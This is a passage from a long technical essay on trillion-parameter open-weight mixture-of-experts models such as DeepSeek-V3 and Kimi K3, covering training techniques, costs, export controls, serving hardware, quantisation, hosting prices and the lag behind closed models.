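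The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computation to this communication at about 1 to 1, so chips that waited for every exchange would be idle half the time. DeepSeek first reduced the traffic. Its GPUs sit in groups of eight, called nodes, and the links inside a node are about 3.2 times as fast as the network between nodes. The router therefore sends each token to experts on at most four nodes. The token crosses the slower network once for each node, and the faster links then carry it to the GPUs that hold its experts.

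DeepSeek overlapped most of the remaining traffic with computation, using a schedule called DualPipe. It feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, so that a chip always has a forward pass for one batch and a backward pass for another. While one batch waits for an exchange of data, the chip computes on the other. Each chip has to keep two copies of its parameters, but the second copy took little extra memory because DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips, leaving four per layer on each.

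Moonshot AI decided that a second copy of a trillion-parameter model would take too much memory. It used an older schedule instead, with more batches in progress at the start so that the chips could keep computing during each exchange. Kimi K2's smaller number of attention heads made this harder by leaving less computation to overlap with the exchanges. The company therefore spread the experts over only 16 chips, the smallest workable number, to shorten the exchanges. It also moved some intermediate results to the main computer's memory and recalculated others when they were needed instead of storing them.

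The exchange gets harder as more parameters become active. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on kimi k3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that running experts across the slower network isn't sustainable for much larger active parameter counts, and that such models probably need larger groups of tightly linked chips or a newer kind of memory. Moonshot AI wrote a communication library called MoonEP for Kimi K3. It gives every chip an equal share of the expert work, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

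### Training with fewer bits

Chips calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. It used more bits for the parts most sensitive to low precision, such as attention, the routers and the output head.

An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range. If one value in a large group is a thousand times bigger than the rest, scaling the group to fit that value pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled values in small groups, so that an extreme value could distort only the values in its own group. It used groups of 128 for the numbers passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters.

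Another problem with the H800 was that it kept only about 14 bits of the running total when it added up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek solved this by moving the partial sum to a 32-bit store after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, 8-bit training changed the loss by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

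Moonshot AI used the same type of chip for Kimi K2 but decided against 8-bit computation because early tests suggested it might make the model worse. It used 8 bits only to store some intermediate results. So 8-bit training evidently isn't necessary at this scale, although it probably saved DeepSeek a lot of time.

Later models use low-precision numbers in more places. DeepSeek halved some of the gradient traffic for V4 by sending gradients in 16 bits with random rounding, according to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026). A value 30% of the way from one representable number to the next is rounded up 30% of the time, so the errors tend to cancel out. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights and included the rounding to 4 bits in training so that the model could adapt to it.

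### Loss spikes and MuonClip

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's prediction error during training. The model may recover by itself, but after a bad spike the developer has to go back to a saved version and repeat the training from there. Sometimes the run never recovers. On a run with thousands of chips, each lost day is expensive.

Kimi K2's risk of spikes came from Muon, its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. The newer Muon treats each grid of parameters as a whole and evens out the change so that a few directions don't dominate it. In Moonshot AI's earlier experiments, models trained with Muon learned substantially more from the same text and compute.

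But Muon also made attention scores grow out of control more often. An attention head scores how much a token should take from an earlier one by multiplying the token's "query", a list of numbers, by the earlier token's "key", another list, and adding up the products. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to spikes. One standard remedy, capping the scores after they are computed, does not stop the queries and keys from growing. Another, rescaling the queries and keys, doesn't work with Kimi K2's attention design, which never builds the full keys when the model is in use.

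Moonshot AI's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it looks up the largest score S in every attention head. If S is above a limit τ, it multiplies both sets of parameters by √(τ/S), which multiplies the scores by τ/S. With a limit of 100 and a largest score of 400, the parameters shrink by half and the score falls to 100. Only the few heads with excessive scores change. Moonshot AI calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip.

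The largest attention scores in Kimi K2 quickly reached the limit of 100, stayed there for about the first 30% of training, and then fell to a stable range by themselves. The loss had no spikes over the 15.5 trillion training tokens.

Nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without the clipping, so the number of spikes it prevented is unknown. Other large runs stayed stable by other means. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with AdamW and never had to return to an earlier version. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a learned gate that made training more stable but 5% slower. Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large with Muon, also without spikes, by rescaling the queries and keys. Their attention design allowed this rescaling, so MuonClip is best understood as a way to use Muon with one particular kind of attention.

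Muon also complicates the division of work between chips. Developers normally save memory by splitting gradients into arbitrary pieces, but Muon needs each grid's complete gradient in one place. For V4, DeepSeek used a packing algorithm to assign whole grids from the model's dense parts to chips, wasting less than 10% of the memory involved.

### Disclosed hardware and costs

DeepSeek's account of V3 is unusually detailed. The company used 2,048 H800s and priced their time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

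| Stage of DeepSeek-V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million total covers only the final run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The calculation also omits salaries, and the rental price it uses is a poor guide to the cost of buying and housing a cluster. DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning, and the 5,000 hours of post-training presumably don't include training that model. The total is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run once everything is known, but developing the model cost much more.

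DeepSeek's figures work out to about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's advertised 16-bit speed. At that rate, Kimi K2's main run would have taken about 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $5 million. Its actual time and cost were probably higher, because Moonshot AI didn't use 8-bit computation. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 31 million GPU-hours and cost $61 million.

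Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs. That is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, twice DeepSeek-V3's total, and on a much faster chip. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost more than $11 million, and newer chips presumably rent for more. Large 3 used 3,000 of the older H200s. SK Telecom's 70-day budget for A.X K2, which has 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, comes to about 860,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's B200. That is less than a third of the total for DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size, though again on a faster chip.

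The training costs of the largest Chinese models are harder to estimate. DeepSeek did not state which chips it used to train V4-Pro. It tested its method for distributing experts on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and found that it sped up text generation by 1.5 to 1.7 times on both, but this doesn't show that it trained the model on Huawei chips. For Kimi K3, even the compute estimate above spans a factor of two, so any dollar figure would be a guess.

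### Export controls and sparse models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers are often said to build large sparse models because these controls left them short of compute, and a sparse model gets more out of each operation. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) similarly argues that DeepSeek looked for savings in its architecture, training and serving because it had limited chips and money.

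Some of DeepSeek's engineering clearly reflects the export controls. NVIDIA made the H800 for China and gave it slower links than the H100 to comply with the first version of those controls. Sending each token to at most four nodes and overlapping communication with computation are sensible responses to slow links.

The H800 kept nearly all of the H100's speed at the arithmetic used in training but communicated with other chips more slowly. An MoE model saves arithmetic but adds communication, so the restrictions on the H800 should, if anything, have favoured dense models. A limit on the total number of chips that Chinese companies could buy would better explain their choice of sparse models.

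Even then, some Chinese developers had enough compute for large runs. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two thirds as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a dense model, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, also dense, took more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. A chip shortage may have seriously constrained DeepSeek without affecting the whole country. Part of DeepSeek's shortage was financial, since the company long refused outside investment, according to Huxiu.

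Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) describes Moonshot AI as short of GPUs, but also reports hearing that Chinese companies get meaningful amounts of training compute by evading export controls. Lambert suggests other reasons for these companies' efficiency: Chinese researchers may cost less, catching up is cheaper than finding new methods, and companies with fewer users can use more of their chips for training. Very little public data is available to test these claims.

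Keeping the number of active parameters low also reduces running costs for any company that serves many users, because the model does less computation per token. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Export controls may have made that shortage worse.

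The strongest evidence against export controls as the main cause is that developers elsewhere also chose MoE. Google built large MoE models before the controls existed, and Mistral and xAI released theirs before DeepSeek-V3. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and still switched to MoE for Llama 4. Sirovatka and colleagues chose a very sparse design for Trinity Large because they wanted a model that was cheap to train and run, and they too had limited time and compute.

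Chip scarcity may have influenced the number of active parameters more than it influenced the choice of MoE itself. Llama 4 Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, nearly eight times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Yet Mistral, a French company, faces no such export controls, and its Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek V4-Pro. A limited budget seems to lead developers to similar designs, whether the limit comes from American export rules or chip prices.

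## The memory and hardware needed to run these models

Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.56 terabytes (TB), and a computer needs quick access to all of them because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. Eight of the newest accelerators, or AI chips, can hold the model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64, because a large group of chips can serve many users at once at a much lower cost per user.

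### The size of the files

Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or 1.39 TB at 4 bits each. The published files are about 170 gigabytes (GB) larger than the 4-bit figure, and the sizes that AMD (2026) gives for each part of the model account for the difference.

About half of the extra space goes to scales. The routed experts use a format called MXFP4, in which a parameter can take only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each positive or negative. Every 32 parameters share an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies them all. With a scale of 1/16, for example, a parameter of 0.30 becomes 4 × 1/16, or 0.25. The scales add a quarter of a bit per parameter:

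2,722.7 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 1,446 GB

The rest of the extra space comes from the 57 billion parameters outside the routed experts, which Moonshot AI kept mostly at 16 bits. They take up 114 GB, instead of the 29 GB they would need at 4 bits.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Chips needed at 80 GB each | Chips needed at 288 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters at 16 bits | 5.56 TB | 70 | 20 |
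| As published | 1.56 TB | 20 | 6 |
| All parameters at exactly 4 bits | 1.39 TB | 18 | 5 |

In practice, these models need more chips because servers usually have eight each and the work has to divide evenly. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 NVIDIA H100s with 80 GB each. The 896 experts in a layer divide evenly among 32 chips, but not among 20 or 24. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a popular program for serving models, gives the minimum as eight NVIDIA B300s or AMD MI355Xs, or sixteen NVIDIA B200s.

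### Memory for the users' text

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In Kimi K3, 24 layers compare each token with all earlier ones, and they keep a compressed record of those tokens called the key-value cache. For a text of a million tokens, about the longest the model accepts, AMD puts the cache at 14.5 GB on every chip. The other 69 layers keep fixed-size summaries, which take up only about 0.4 GB in total.

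AMD estimates that Kimi K3's weights and a single text of one million tokens take up 71% of the memory on eight MI355Xs with 288 GB each. Older chips leave much less room. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user reported running the model on sixteen NVIDIA H200s with 141 GB each. The weights took up 103 GB per chip, leaving room for a cache of 308,608 tokens shared by all users, less than a third of one maximum-length text.

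Kimi K3.1 Pro reduces the computation needed for long texts, but probably not the memory. As Raschka explains, the 24 layers now read at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens for each new token. The model still has to store all the earlier tokens, because a later step may select any of them.

### The speed for a single user

To generate a token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory. For Kimi K3, that is about 137 GB, made up of 26 GB for the chosen experts and 111 GB for everything else. The experts' share is small because their parameters are stored in fewer bits. Eight MI355Xs, which can each read 8 TB a second, could in theory do this about 470 times a second.

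vLLM measured 111 tokens a second for one user on eight NVIDIA GB300s, which have similar memory speed, and 118 on sixteen. Doubling the number of chips made generation only 6% faster, so memory speed can't be the main limit. Communication between chips is a likely cause. It took up most of the time in the simulations described earlier, and *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* found an even larger share, 95.6%, for DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

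Adding a small draft model speeds up generation more than adding chips does. The draft model proposes seven tokens, and Kimi K3 checks them in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. This raised the speed on sixteen chips from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The method works best on predictable text, yielding about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and 2.6 in creative writing.

### Batching and the case for 64 chips

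Serving one user at a time wastes most of the hardware's computing capacity. When tokens are processed in a batch, a chip reads an expert's parameters once and applies them to every token routed to that expert. During text generation, each user normally contributes one token to each batch.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a large batch to benefit fully, because different tokens use different experts. If the router chose 16 of the 896 experts at random, the share of a layer's experts that n tokens use would be:

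1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ

| Tokens in the batch | Experts used per layer | Weights read | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 16 | 25% | 473 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,101 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,543 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,558 GB | 1.5 GB |

A batch of 64 tokens requires reading eight times as much data from memory as a single token, or an eighth as much per token. Beyond 256 tokens, nearly every expert is in use, so further tokens add almost no reading.

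Much larger batches are still worthwhile. At its highest advertised speed, an MI355X can do about 1,260 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds about two expert parameters, and each needs two operations per token, so an expert has to process about 335 tokens at once to keep the chip fully busy. Only one token in 56 goes to any given expert, so the full batch needs about 19,000 tokens. The number needed is probably closer to half that, because Kimi K3 uses 8-bit numbers for its intermediate results, and chips process those more slowly.

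Serving thousands of users at once takes a lot of memory. By AMD's figures, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 0.6 GB, so 10,000 such conversations take up about 6 TB, nearly four times as much as the model. Eight MI355Xs have 2.3 TB of memory in total, and 64 have 18 TB.

Moonshot AI recommends "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators" for a related reason. A supernode is a large group of chips with fast links between them, and the company says a larger group runs the model more efficiently. The recommendation is therefore about the cost of serving many people, and far fewer chips can serve a small number of users.

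Hosts have to balance the speed each user gets against the total output for all users. According to vLLM, splitting every matrix of parameters among a few chips gives each user fast answers but leaves little memory for other users' text. Spreading the experts over many chips raises total output, but the network between chips can slow each user's answers. vLLM's most efficient set-ups process more than 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, although that figure may include the users' input. With one user on sixteen GPUs, the rate is only about 7 tokens a second per GPU.

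Many hosts also use separate chips for reading a prompt and for writing the answer. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. It writes the answer one token at a time, so memory speed matters more. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts the model, explains that the two jobs slow each other down when they share chips.

### Fewer bits per parameter

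Quantisation, or storing parameters with fewer bits, usually happens after training and loses some accuracy. Moonshot AI reduced this loss of accuracy with quantisation-aware training, which rounds parameters during training and began when Kimi K3 was learning from example answers. This method keeps a more precise copy of each parameter but uses the rounded value to make predictions. The prediction error then includes the effect of rounding, and training adjusts the precise copy to reduce that error. Moonshot AI published the experts only in 4 bits, so outsiders can't measure how much accuracy was lost to rounding.

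Tests on other models give some idea of how much performance is lost. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, converted the experts of three models to a 4-bit NVIDIA format and used 4 bits for the numbers passing through those experts. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 kept 99.4% of its average score on six benchmarks. Qwen3.5-397B kept 98.4%, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 85.1 to 78.9, so a small average loss can include a larger loss in a particular skill.

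Models lose more quality when they are compressed below 4 bits per parameter. In *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* (2026), Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, compared its versions of Kimi K3 with the published one. "Agreement" in the table is how often a compressed version and the published one rank the same next token first. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text, and lower is better.

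| Unsloth's name | Size | Average bits per parameter | Agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 100% | 1.46 |
| Dynamic 2-bit | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% | 1.74 |
| Dynamic 1-bit | 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% | 2.58 |

The smallest version ranks a different token first about one time in five. Many of those differences may be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but a single wrong token can break a program. Unsloth calls this version "surprisingly usable", though it has an interest in saying so and gives no scores on real tasks. The compression method also matters, since Unsloth reports a perplexity of 54.6 for another group's slightly larger file.

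QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits on a single server with eight H200s. It generated about 57 tokens a second for one user, while the sixteen H200s in the user's report generated only 16.8 with the published weights. The smaller files explain little of the difference, because the attention parameters, which every token needs, are the same size in both. Better software and not having to send data between two servers probably helped. QuantTrio hasn't published benchmark scores for this version.

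### Removing experts and weights

Another way to shrink a model is to remove some of its experts. *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF* starts from Unsloth's smallest version and removes 256 of the 896 experts in each layer. This reduces it from 594 GB to 441 GB, so it fits on one Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer, with 512 GB of memory. Its developer kept the experts that matter most for English and programming and deliberately gave up ability in Chinese and Japanese. The developer confirmed that it can solve real programming tasks but doesn't say how often it succeeds compared with the full model.

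Lee and colleagues instead removed half the weights inside each expert. Some NVIDIA chips can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, which here keeps two of every four pairs of weights. The program chooses which pairs to keep and rounds them to 4 bits in the same process, so it can account for the combined error. It also gives more importance to errors on tokens for which the router relies heavily on that expert.

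With half of its experts' weights removed, Kimi K2.5 kept 96.1% of its average score, compared with 91.1% for the best earlier method, but its error rate on school mathematics problems doubled from 5.6% to 11.3%. The server's total output was 1.18 times that of the fastest ordinary 4-bit software. That gain is modest for removing so many weights, so the method is more attractive where memory is the main problem. Larger models seem to lose less of their score, since the smaller Qwen3-30B kept only 89.3%.

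### Experts in ordinary memory or on disk

A computer can keep a sparse model's experts in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, and the rest of the model on a GPU. This works well because each token needs only a few experts. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* reports running compressed versions of Kimi K3 on a server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory.

The smaller Kimi K2.5 can run on a powerful home computer. A forum comment by KolmogorovComp quotes a guide, apparently Unsloth's, that estimates a speed of about 10 tokens a second for a version with 1.8 bits per parameter. This version needs one 24 GB GPU and about 256 GB of ordinary memory. If the computer has to read experts from disk instead of memory, the speed may fall below 2 tokens a second.

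The company SQLite Cloud has run Kimi K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. Its developers describe the program they used, WASTE, in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. WASTE keeps about 27 GB of the model in memory and reads experts from disk as the router chooses them. It generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 25 minutes, plus the time for the reasoning that Kimi K3 always generates first.

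Generating each token requires about 17 GB of expert data, and the laptop's disk delivers less than 13 GB a second. WASTE already stores the experts at 3 bits per parameter. Keeping recently used experts in memory helps only a little, because the next token mostly needs different ones.

Reading a prompt is more efficient because WASTE can process several tokens together. Processing 16 tokens together took 2.35 times fewer reads than processing them separately, though the developers may have measured this on a smaller Kimi model. With random routing in Kimi K3, batching would reduce reads by a factor of only 1.14. Tokens from the same text therefore seem to share many experts, which suggests that the batching table above overstates the reads needed for related texts.

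### Hosts and prices

Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day its weights came out. Most charged Moonshot AI's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million for input it has recently processed and still has in its cache, which covers more than 90% of the input in programming work. The licence requires hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement, so a large cloud provider can't just download the weights and sell access.

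These prices depend on processing many requests at once. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or $2 each. At that rate, the sixteen H200s in the user's report would cost $32 an hour. With one request at a time, a million output tokens would cost about $530. With 54 requests at once, total output rose to 147 tokens a second, which would lower the cost to about $60. QuantTrio's compressed version produced 800 to 900 tokens a second for 64 requests on eight H200s, or about $5 per million tokens, excluding the cost of processing prompts.

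A company that rents its own chips therefore needs steady, heavy use to save money. At $15 per million output tokens, $64 buys about 4.3 million tokens. Hyperstack's 32 GPUs would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens a second around the clock to match that price, ignoring input charges. Many companies will have other reasons to run a model themselves, such as keeping confidential data on their own machines.

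Hosts can use Chinese chips instead of American ones. DeepSeek serves its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026). On 2 December, DeepSeek published the core software for running the model on these chips, but left out some parts of the full service, such as the shared cache and the program that balances work between copies of the model. Requests averaged 98,400 tokens of input, yet the median wait for the first token was 0.277 seconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second.

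The wait is short mostly because DeepSeek already had 97.2% of the input in its cache, so an average request had fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process. The results show that Huawei's chips can handle a real service, but V4.1 Flash belongs to DeepSeek's lighter line of models. Those results are weaker evidence of how well the chips would serve a model the size of V4-Pro or Kimi K3.

Two hosts can also produce different answers from the same weights. One may compress the model further, cut off long reasoning or format requests differently. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's quality can become very unstable if the software doesn't send the model its earlier reasoning with each new turn. The vLLM team has occasionally found that its software failed to recognise the format Kimi K3 used to request a tool, such as a web search.

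Careful hosting can avoid most of the loss. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Kimi K3 scored 93.9% with vLLM's software and 93.5% in Moonshot AI's own test. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the companies that host Kimi K3, so customers have to test hosts on their own tasks.

### Who can run a trillion-parameter model

The table shows how fast Kimi models generate text for a single user on different hardware.

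| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 64 GB, experts on disk | Kimi K3, 3-bit experts | 0.3 |
| Computer with a 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory | Kimi K2.5, 1.8 bits | about 10 |
| Cluster of Mac Studios | Kimi K3 | 15 |
| 16 H200s | Kimi K3 as published | 17 |
| 8 H200s | Kimi K3, 2.5-bit experts | 57 |
| 8 GB300s | Kimi K3 as published | 111 |

An individual can run a heavily compressed trillion-parameter model at home at a usable speed, but with some loss of quality. Avoiding that loss takes several expensive computers. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a December 2025 test in which four Mac Studios ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at about 28 tokens a second, using less than 500 watts. According to Pinggy, a single Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory can hold the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per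 parameter.

The published version of Kimi K3 needs slightly more memory than three such machines have. According to MindStudio, the number of machines has to be a power of two, so the model would need four. MindStudio puts the price at around $16,000 each, or about $64,000 for the cluster. The cluster MindStudio describes took about four hours to build a web application, while a cloud service using closed models took 15 minutes.

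A university with a modern computing cluster can run a trillion-parameter model on one server. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest unit for the 4-bit weights, and Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to do this on a shared research cluster. Kimi K3 is harder to run. The user's report shows that two H200 servers are enough, but NVIDIA's standard configuration for the same chip uses four.

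A medium-sized company can buy a server with eight of the newest chips or rent older ones. Renting from Hyperstack continuously costs about $560,000 a year, which many companies can afford but would find hard to justify for occasional questions. Cloud providers and large AI companies are the ones that can follow Moonshot AI's advice to use 64 or more chips, because they have enough users to keep them busy.

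### The lag on consumer hardware

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the performance of the best AI systems within a year or less. This is consistent with the growth in model size because the finding concerns what small models can do, not whether the leading models themselves will soon fit on a consumer GPU. A 24 GB card can hold at most about 45 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, a sixtieth of Kimi K3's total.

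The largest open models now need far more hardware than earlier ones did. At 4.25 bits per parameter, BLOOM would fit on four such cards, while the published Kimi K3 would need 66. Someone with one card has to wait for a developer to train a small model that performs as well as today's large ones.

Epoch AI's list of open-model research to the end of October 2026 has no update to the consumer finding. It includes a May 2026 estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, but those open models can be far too large for a home computer. The one-year figure may still be roughly right for tasks that depend mostly on reasoning, but is less likely to hold for recalling obscure facts.

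## How much of a model's ability comes from its size

Size explains only part of how good a model is. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the tests. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Moonshot AI improved its Kimi K2 series by more points than separated open models from closed ones at the time, without adding any parameters. Larger models recall more facts, but much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and office work has come from better training.

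### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed models by about four months from January to May 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released so far and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

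Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how much this choice matters. It scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro that November. By score alone, K2.6 had reached the closed level of five months earlier. But the uncertainty in each score is larger than Gemini's two-point lead, so the two would probably count as level under the generous test. Closed models led by an average of 8 points over the whole period, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

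Mozilla used a different kind of data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the best open one can complete tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also finds that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but results since September suggest they are falling further behind.

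Timing each benchmark separately gives a wider gap, measured from when a closed model first reaches a given score, such as 40%, to when an open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. Across 17 benchmarks, the recent gap is about 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

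The difference most likely arises because public questions leak into training data, or because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. However, testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Testers also usually run more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score first.

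Estimates of the lag between open and closed models also depend on the matching rule and the subject tested. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb matches each open model with the first closed model to score at least as high. By that rule, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, even though the closed leader was 9 points ahead. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI later put that lag at six to seven months.

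| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| ECI, generous match | 4 |
| METR task length, Mozilla's fit | 4.4 |
| ECI, strict match | 6 |
| Public benchmarks, timed separately | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks, timed separately | 8 to 10 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | about 7 |

### Kimi K3 and its closed rivals

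Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models of July 2026. Moonshot AI compared it with four of them, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first on 11 of the 35 benchmarks that didn't test vision, but led by less than a point on six of those 11.

| Benchmark | Subject | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
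| MCPMark-Verified | Using software tools | 94.5 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
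| CritPt | Physics research problems | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

Some of K3's leads may be overstated. On 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, Claude Fable 5 handed over to a fallback, which Moonshot AI says may have lowered Claude's score. Different models also ran in different agent programs. However, independent results place K3 at a similar level. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, behind the same two closed models. According to Mozilla, K3 also debuted in first place in a ranking of website code, in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote the code.

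Closed developers have since moved well ahead. The table shows the best open and closed scores on successive versions of the Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro appears before November because Moonshot AI had promised to release its weights.

| Date, 2026 | Index version | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| July | 4.1 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
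| 23 October | 4.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| November | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 or 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 or 19 |

The gap grew from 3 points to 12 in four days with no new model on either side. Willison reported the 3-point gap in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the 12-point gap after revising the index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or answers. The increase fits the wider lag on private tests. But the revision also removed some tests that suited Kimi models, including GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which K3.1 Pro was nearly level with Opus 5.5, and a long-document test on which K3 had beaten its closed rivals. The change of tests therefore probably explains some of the increase, but the published scores don't show how much.

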